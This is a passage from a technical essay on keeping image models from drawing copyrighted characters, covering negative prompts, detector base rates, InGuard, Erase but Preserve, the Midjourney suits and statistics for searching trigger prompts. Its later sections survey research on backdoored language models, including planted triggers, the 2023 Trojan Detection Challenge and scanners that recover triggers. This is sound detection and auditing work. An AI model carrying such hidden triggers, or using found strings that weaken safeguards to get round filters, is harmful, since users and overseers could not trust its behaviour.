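ε̂ = ε(x, n) + w · [ε(x, p) − ε(x, n)]

With w = 3, the value used for Playground, this becomes

ε̂ = 3 · ε(x, p) − 2 · ε(x, n)

The system multiplies the network's prediction for the user's prompt p by three, then subtracts twice its prediction for the negative prompt n. If p asks for a plumber and n contains "red cap" and "Mario", this pushes the picture towards plumbers and away from red caps and Mario.

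The formula also explains why a negative prompt is weak when it matches the user's prompt. If both are "Mario", the two predictions are identical and ε̂ equals ε(x, p). This removes the extra strength that guidance gives to the name, but the network still draws Mario. Rewriting the user's prompt first makes p and n different, so the difference between the predictions is no longer zero and guidance can steer the image away from Mario.

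The results from He and colleagues fit this account. The table gives the average number of characters detected out of 50. Five of the ten keywords come from the EmbeddingSim ranking and five from LAION.

| Negative prompt | User's prompt is the name | Prompt after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
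| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Character's name and five LAION keywords | 20.7 | 5.0 |
| Character's name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The phrase "copyrighted character" does nothing useful on its own, presumably because copyright isn't visible in a picture. Ten well-chosen keywords work about as well as the name. Combining the name with keywords works better than either alone, but the second five keywords add at most a small gain, since the difference between 5.0 and 4.3 is within the variation between runs.

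The full combination also cut detections on other image models, from 33.0 to 1.7 on Stable Diffusion XL, from 33.7 to 2.0 on DeepFloyd IF and from 24.7 to 4.7 on PixArt-α. The drop was smaller on VideoFusion, from 28.3 to 11.3.

In all these tests, the user typed the character's name. For users who typed an indirect anchor instead, He and colleagues report only the effect of adding the name as a negative prompt, without rewriting the user's prompt.

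| User's prompt | No negative prompt | Name as negative prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-word description | 21.0 | 10.3 | 51% |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 | 7.0 | 50% |
| 5 LAION keywords | 19.7 | 12.3 | 37% |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 | 26% |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 | 46% |

So the figure of 4.3 doesn't apply to accidental requests, where the measured safeguard removed at most about half of the characters. Rewriting and keywords might lower these numbers further, but that needs to be tested.

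The side effects of negative prompts also need a better test. CONS barely changed in these experiments, but it measures only whether the image matches the character's general type. If a customer asks for a plumber in a red cap and the negative prompt removes the cap, CONS can stay high. A company should test its negative prompts on harmless requests that use the same words.

### Knowing which character to avoid

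A negative prompt with Mario's name and keywords is useful only if the system has detected that the request may produce Mario. He et al. assume a component that detects this, and they tried two ways to build one. The first uses a language model to judge whether the prompt resembles any copyrighted character. The second compares the prompt's embedding with a database of character descriptions and flags the prompt if the closest description has a cosine similarity above 0.7.

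In a test on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts, the language model flagged 93.68% of the character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.32% of the ordinary prompts. In the same test, the database method did slightly worse, flagging 91.26% of the descriptions and 4.36% of the ordinary prompts.

An accuracy of about 95% sounds excellent, but half of the test prompts described characters, and very few real requests may do so. If a share π of requests seek a character, the share of flags that are correct is

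(0.9368 · π) / (0.9368 · π + 0.0332 · (1 − π))

If 100 of 10,000 requests are meant to produce a character, the detector flags about 94 of them and about 329 of the other 9,900. Only 94 of the 423 flags, or about 22%, are correct. That share falls to about 3% if 1 request in 1,000 is meant to produce a character, and rises to 76% if 1 in 10 is.

The 22% share of correct flags is uncertain because the false-positive rate comes from only 200 prompts. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1.6% to 6.8%, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 12% to 37%. The researchers also picked ordinary prompts that were unlikely to raise copyright issues. Requests for ordinary plumbers and original superheroes would probably cause more false alarms.

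How much this matters depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. Refusing them all would turn away 329 innocent customers to stop 94 requests. If the service added a negative prompt instead, most of those customers would still get a usable picture. But the negative prompt has to name the character, and the published test measures only whether the detector detected a character, not whether it identified the right one.

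Accidental requests are harder still. A language model can easily connect a 60-word description of a moustached plumber with Mario, but "screencap" doesn't resemble any particular character. A list of measured trigger prompts helps most here. If a search has shown that two words together produce Mario in 60% of images, the service can look for that pair in incoming prompts and add his name to the negative prompt without guessing what the customer meant.

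### Requests that only resemble a character

A good test of false alarms needs prompts that come close to a protected character without asking for one, and Alibaba's *InGuard* includes them. Its policy protects five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. The prompts it should act on mention one of these characters directly. It should leave alone prompts for other copyrighted characters such as Luffy, companions such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star, and lookalikes such as the earless blue robot mentioned earlier.

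*InGuard* works at three points inside the image model:

1. A small classifier reads the embeddings that the model's text encoder has already produced and predicts whether the prompt involves a protected character.
2. If it does, the system weakens the parts of the prompt's word vectors that point towards the character's name. It doesn't refuse the request.
3. Partway through generation, a detector checks an estimate of the finished picture and stops the process if it finds a protected character.

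The second step uses a projection. Suppose the direction of Elsa's name is (1, 0) and a word in the prompt has the vector (3, 4). Removing everything along that direction leaves (0, 4). The real method also accounts for the rest of the prompt and blends the old and new vectors, so that words with little connection to the character change less.

For the third step, let t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean picture, and let v be the direction of change that the network predicts. The estimate of the finished picture is

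x̂₁ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v

The network has already calculated v, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. The tested systems ran this check after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps, so stopping a request saved at least half of the steps.

This last check is the most relevant to indirect anchors because it analyzes the picture and doesn't depend on a word list. If a generic prompt starts to produce Doraemon, the detector may recognize him.

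Across five image models, 97.9% to 98.8% of all requests ended with a safe image or no image. The system blocked or noticeably changed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of filters that check the prompt and the finished image. These figures combine protected characters with pornography and gore. They also combine lookalikes with every other kind of harmless prompt, which could hide a high error rate on lookalikes. If lookalikes made up 3% of the harmless prompts, a system that blocked or noticeably changed all of them and nothing else would have an overall rate of only 3%.

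These results also don't establish how well the system handles indirect anchors. The annotator found a protected character in only 0.03% to 0.07% of the images from the 7,501 prompts that shouldn't produce one, which is two to five images per model. Lookalike prompts therefore almost never produced the real character by the benchmark's strict standard, under which a wrong hairstyle or missing headwear normally means no hit. Each model also drew only one image per prompt. A filter that only matched names could do very well on the character prompts. The benchmark is useful for checking whether a safeguard blocks too much, and a company should pair it with trigger prompts that are known to work.

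### Replacing the character with a stand-in

The more recent *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's prompt unchanged and replaces the character inside the model. The method learns a new embedding for each protected character that produces a figure of roughly the same shape but with different details. The paper's term for this replacement, "anchor", is confusing because an indirect anchor produces the character itself.

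The program finds the stand-in by minimising

α · L_S + β · L_D

Here L_S is the difference in overall shape between what the model draws for the character's name and for the stand-in. The program measures it on blurred pictures, so fine details don't count. L_D is the negative of the model's error when it uses the stand-in to reconstruct a reference picture of the character. Minimising L_D increases that error, which favours embeddings that reproduce the character's details poorly. The weights α and β balance the two aims.

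The system replaces the embeddings of the character's name with the stand-in partway through generation, once the picture's layout has settled. This delay keeps the background and composition closer to the original. When Li and colleagues made the replacement from the first step, detections fell further, but the pictures changed much more.

The test covered 80 animation characters, with 100 images each. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector LLaVA-1.5 found the character in 66.9% of the original images and 6.0% of the altered ones. A second detector, BLIP-3, found it in 64.7% and 4.0%. With ordinary negative prompts, the two detectors found the character in 11.1% and 11.5% of images. The method also worked on Z-Image, a newer transformer-based model, where LLaVA-1.5 found the character in 7.9% of the altered images.

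One experiment shows that the text encoder spreads some of the information about a character beyond the name, to positions where the user typed nothing. The method also changes the embeddings of the marker that ends the prompt and of the padding after it. Without that change, LLaVA-1.5 found the character in 12.7% of images, about twice as many as with it.

An operator can also replace the original embedding only partly, by mixing it with the replacement. This is useful if a company's policy allows some resemblance. Minnie Mouse became recognisable with a much smaller share of the original embedding than Stitch did, so the mixture needs to be tested for each character.

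Like a name filter, the method misses accidental requests that don't contain a term from a list prepared in advance. "Videogame, plumber" contains none of Mario's names, so the system wouldn't change it. Adding "plumber" to the list would catch this prompt but would also put a stand-in for Mario into pictures of real plumbers. A rule that acts only when both words appear would be more precise, and minimal prompts could supply such rules. Li and colleagues didn't test this, so a company would have to measure how many characters such rules stop and how many harmless pictures they change.

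### Test prompts in court

Generic prompts are also part of the film studios' lawsuits against Midjourney. Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company in September 2025, three months after Disney and Universal did. Its complaint alleges that Midjourney produces Warner's characters when a user types "classic comic book superhero battle", which names none of them. Midjourney has demanded all of the studios' test prompts.

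Each of these is one side's position. The allegation isn't a court's finding about what the prompt does, and the demand doesn't show that the studios left out anything important. Hoag and colleagues listed the Disney and Universal case among those still being litigated. The Chinese decision on Ultraman is a ruling, but it concerned a different service under a different country's law.

The dispute over prompts matters because a complaint naturally shows the successes. Suppose each image from the superhero prompt has a 10% chance of showing a Warner character, and Midjourney returns four images at a time. Running the prompt ten times would then give a 98.5% chance of at least one picture of a Warner character. A prompt that works every time could produce the same picture. To tell the two kinds of prompt apart, a reader needs every run of the prompt, with the dates, settings and model version.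 A list of the other prompts the studios tried would show how hard it was to find one that worked.

A large number of failed prompts would help Midjourney argue that customers seldom get these characters by accident. A small number would support the studios' claim that the characters appear readily, and would answer the charge that the studios had picked a few lucky images. How much weight the failures should carry is a legal question for the court.

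Even a complete record of the studios' tests wouldn't show how often ordinary customers get the characters, because the studios were trying to get them. Measuring that would take a random sample of customers' prompts and the resulting images, which Midjourney is best placed to supply.

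## Measuring what a search misses

If a person confirms that 160 of 200 images generated from "videogame, plumber" show Mario, then the model can produce Mario from those words. A search that finds no such prompt is much weaker evidence that the model can't produce him, because the words that work may be ones nobody tried. Similarly, when a developer has tried to erase a concept from a model, other words might still produce it even if its name no longer does.

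### What an empty result rules out

If a prompt's true hit rate is p, the chance of getting no hits in n seeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Seeds with no hits | Upper limit on the hit rate | Time on Playground |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Under a minute |
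| 20 | 14% | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 45 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7.6 hours |

The Wilson interval for no hits in 100 seeds has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7%, mainly because it allows for error in both directions. With a true rate below either limit, a busy service could still produce thousands of pictures of Mario.

The quick screening of word pairs described earlier is good at finding strong triggers but discards most of the weak ones, because it tests each pair on only five seeds and keeps only pairs with at least two hits. A pair with a true hit rate of 20% fails this screen about 74% of the time.

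These limits also hold only if the detector never misses the character. If it finds him in only 80% of the images that show him, the limit after 100 seeds with no detection rises from 3.0% to 3.7%.

None of this covers prompts that nobody tried, but a random sample can help with that. If a searcher draws 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs at random and none is a trigger, as many as 34 could still be triggers. But searchers usually test the most promising pairs first. The remaining pairs are then probably less promising, but no formula can use that to limit how many of them could be triggers.

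Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many trigger pairs both missed. Suppose one finds 12 pairs and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second search found half of the first one's pairs, so if it does equally well on all pairs, its 10 are half of a total of 20. Together the searches found 16, so both missed about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the same obvious pairs.

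### Planting triggers to measure recall

Recall is the share of existing triggers that a search finds. Calculating it requires knowing how many triggers exist, so testers usually plant them. One person fine-tunes a model so that chosen words produce a chosen concept, checks that each trigger works, and gives the model to a searcher who hasn't seen the list. If the searcher finds 18 of 30 planted triggers, recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. Running the same search on a second model, trained the same way but without the planted examples, shows how often the search reports triggers that nobody planted.

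The planted behaviour can be harmless. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for instance, cites research on triggers that make a language model switch to another language.

If the vocabulary is small, a searcher can test every pair of words instead of planting triggers. Testing all 1,225 pairs of 50 words gives a nearly complete list of the strong trigger pairs among them. The searcher can then count how many of those pairs fall outside a ranking's top 100. This count doesn't include triggers that use words missing from the 50.

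### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Most of the evidence on planted triggers comes from text models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in the language model Pythia, ten for each of 100 outputs. Participants received the model's weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, using up to two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor. Auditors seldom have this much help, since they rarely know the exact outputs to look for.

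The organisers used two scores. Recall compared the guesses with the planted triggers. For one output, with planted triggers Y and guesses X, it was

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y), summed over y in Y, with the maximum over x in X

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A recall of 0.167 therefore means that a team's closest guesses overlapped slightly with the triggers, not that the team found a sixth of them. The other score, REASR, measured how closely the model's output matched the planted output when the model was given a guess.

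| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | Not reported |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, another token-by-token optimiser | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce the planted outputs almost perfectly, but its guesses resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. This happened because many other strings also produced those outputs, and optimising for an output does not favour the planted ones. In the practice models, participants could easily find strings that forced an output more strongly than its planted trigger did. The organisers tried to fix this in the final models, with limited success.

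A useful control would be to run the same search on the model before anyone planted a concept in it. If the search found strings that forced the same outputs there, finding such strings in the altered model would not be evidence that someone planted the concept.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) again gives a best recall of about 0.17. It summarises experiments from the same competition and lists the same baseline scores, so it isn't an independent replication. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research problems for AI agents, includes a similar contest for models that write code. That contest uses the same two scores and limits each trigger to ten tokens.

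Someone looking for words that produce Mario is in a similar position to the winning team. "Videogame, plumber" and "video game Italian" have both produced him, and neither is the "real" trigger. Finding one proves that the model can draw him, but a filter that blocks only that one leaves the others working.

### Recovering triggers in 2026

Microsoft researchers got much better results by making the model leak its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. In their main test, the model repeats a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner works as follows:

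1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often repeat training examples, trigger included.
2. Collect the fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Rank the fragments by their effect on the model. When a real trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes less likely.
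4. Add each of the ten best fragments to ordinary prompts, and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and in five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These samples are small. The confidence interval for the 88% rate is 74% to 95%, and it should be wider because many of the models share the same base and training data. No false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%.

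In the published list of results, the top candidate matches the planted trigger exactly in 25 of the 41 fixed-output models, or 61%. Most of the other working candidates are pieces of the trigger or longer strings that contain it. In two models, the candidate shares little more than the opening vertical bar with the trigger, but it worked every time. The gap between finding a working string and finding the planted one is still much smaller than in the 2023 competition, probably because the scanner takes its candidates from leaked training text rather than searching every possible string.

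However, the main test had favourable conditions, because half of the training examples contained the trigger, always as the same string. By contrast, pictures of Mario are a tiny share of an image model's training data, and their captions vary.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model that reacts to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the planted behaviour, and that text would not have triggered it. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner mainly for fixed phrases, so this result shows a limit of the method but does not contradict their figures.

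*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 language models with planted triggers. Three gradient-based methods, including GCG, never recovered a trigger and instead found strings that weakened the model's safeguards in general. A much simpler method tried about 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the planted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and behaviour and was in the top three in 17.

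That result measures how well the method ranks the trigger more than how often it would find it, because the researchers added the trigger to the 24,000 tokens themselves and inserted every token at the position used in training. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random draw of 24,000 would include the trigger about 19% of the time. If the method then ranked it first in half of those draws, it would find the trigger in about 9% of attempts. Testing the entire vocabulary would avoid missing single-token triggers through sampling, but even 24,000 tokens at 20 seeds each would take seven weeks on the image model Playground.

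A high rank can also be meaningless. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the planted behaviour. A searcher who tested only the planted trigger would have seen a high success rate but could not have told whether the trigger had any special effect.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues reverse-engineered such triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the altered model to describe its own trigger.

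### Where the missing prompts go

A search can lose a trigger prompt at several stages, and the losses multiply:

recall = P(on the list) · P(tested, if on the list) · P(recognised, if tested)

Suppose 70% of the trigger prompts use only words on the candidate list, the searcher tests 60% of those, and the screening and the detector together recognise 80% of the ones tested. Each stage keeps most of the triggers that reach it, but the search as a whole finds only 34% of them.

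A search can find only the triggers on its candidate list. The list that He and colleagues used held only words that GPT-4 connected with the character. Zheng and Fang similarly note that an auditor can't list every attribute a model may have learned. A searcher can estimate what the list misses by adding a few hundred random common words to it. If some of them turn out to be triggers, the original list was too narrow.

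A ranking may also miss prompts if an outsider has to rely on public captions instead of the model's training captions. The Microsoft scanner avoids a similar problem by making a language model repeat its training text, but an image model outputs pictures, not captions. A searcher could measure the effect of substitute captions by ranking the words for an open model twice, once with its known training captions and once with others, and counting the trigger prompts that each ranking finds.

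Every stage of a search is more likely to miss little-known characters. The language model may have no information about them, few captions name them, and the detector may not recognise them. Hoag and colleagues suspected that their own detector had this last problem. If a detector recognised an obscure character in only 20% of the images that showed him, 100 seeds with no detections would put the upper limit on how often the model draws him at 15% instead of 3%. An empty result could then mean either that the model can't draw him or that the detector missed him when it did.

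Lists of trigger words also go out of date when a company updates its model. Even retraining on the same data can change what a search finds. Three of the Llama models in the Microsoft study differed only in their random seed. The scanner recovered the exact trigger in one, found a working string that barely resembled it in another, and found no working trigger in the third. Changing the base model can matter more. Hughes and colleagues planted a strongly negative tone in several models, and their best trigger worked 85% of the time in one and 5% in another.

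Retesting 20 old trigger prompts at 20 seeds each takes about an hour on Playground. The retest shows which triggers have stopped working, but finding new ones requires a new search.

### Whether the captions cause the link

The words that appear most often with a character's name in captions are generally the best at producing the character. This correlation could arise even if the captions didn't teach the model to link those words to the character. Captions mention Mario's red hat because he wears one. A model that had learned "red hat" entirely from other pictures would still draw a red hat on request, and the result would look a bit more like Mario.

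The counts also include only captions that name Mario, but the model could learn the link just as well from a picture of him captioned "videogame plumber".

An experiment could settle whether captions cause the link between "plumber" and Mario. Researchers would make two copies of a training set. They would delete "plumber" from the caption of every picture of Mario in one copy, and delete the same number of unrelated words from those captions in the other. They would train a model on each copy and compare the hit rates of "videogame, plumber" on the same seeds. If captions cause the link, the rate should be much lower for the model trained without "plumber" in Mario's captions. Researchers could also replace "plumber" with "gardener" in those captions and see whether "videogame, gardener" starts to produce him.

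A new image model that reuses CLIP as its text encoder could inherit a link between "plumber" and "Mario", because CLIP learned from its own captions and may already place the two words near each other. The researchers would have to retrain the encoder too, or use an invented character absent from the encoder's training data. The invented character is probably the better choice, because fine-tuning an existing model on it takes far less compute than training both an image model and an encoder from scratch.

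Experiments with planted associations come close to this test. After Naseh and colleagues added captioned pictures to an image model's training data, prompts containing both "president" and "writing" produced a bald president in a red tie far more often than they did in the clean model. Captioned pictures can therefore create such a link, but Mario's link may have arisen differently.

Planted triggers in text models also suggest that counting will always miss some words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the same behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to phrases such as "President Biden", and it also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A count of the planted examples would have ranked both names at the bottom, because neither was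 a planted phrase. If image models generalise in the same way, some of Mario's triggers will be words that seldom or never appeared with him.

### What a report of a search should state

Readers can judge a search only if they know what the searcher tried and how. The entries below describe an invented search for Mario.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a hit | Anyone would name the figure as Mario; people in costume count, Luigi doesn't |
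| Model and settings | Playground v2.5, 50 steps, guidance scale 3, with the date of the test |
| Prompts tried | All 1,225 pairs of 50 words from GPT-4, without "Mario", "Luigi" or "Nintendo" |
| Seeds | 5 per pair, 20 new ones for pairs that pass, 200 more for the finalists |
| Detector error | Sensitivity 80% and specificity 97%, from 300 images of this search that two people labelled |
| Selection rule | At least 2 hits in 5, then at least 15 in 20, fixed before the first image |
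| Result | 6 trigger pairs, with rates and intervals from the last 200 seeds only |
| Failures | The other 1,219 pairs, each with its number of seeds and hits |
| Recall | 18 of 30 planted pairs, in a separate test model |

The searcher should list each failed pair with the number of seeds tried, because a pair that gave no hits in five seeds could still have a hit rate of 45%. Getting no hits in 100 seeds would rule that rate out. On a closed service, the searcher should also list refusals separately from images without the character. A refusal doesn't show whether the model can draw the character, and the same prompt may start working when the company changes its filter.
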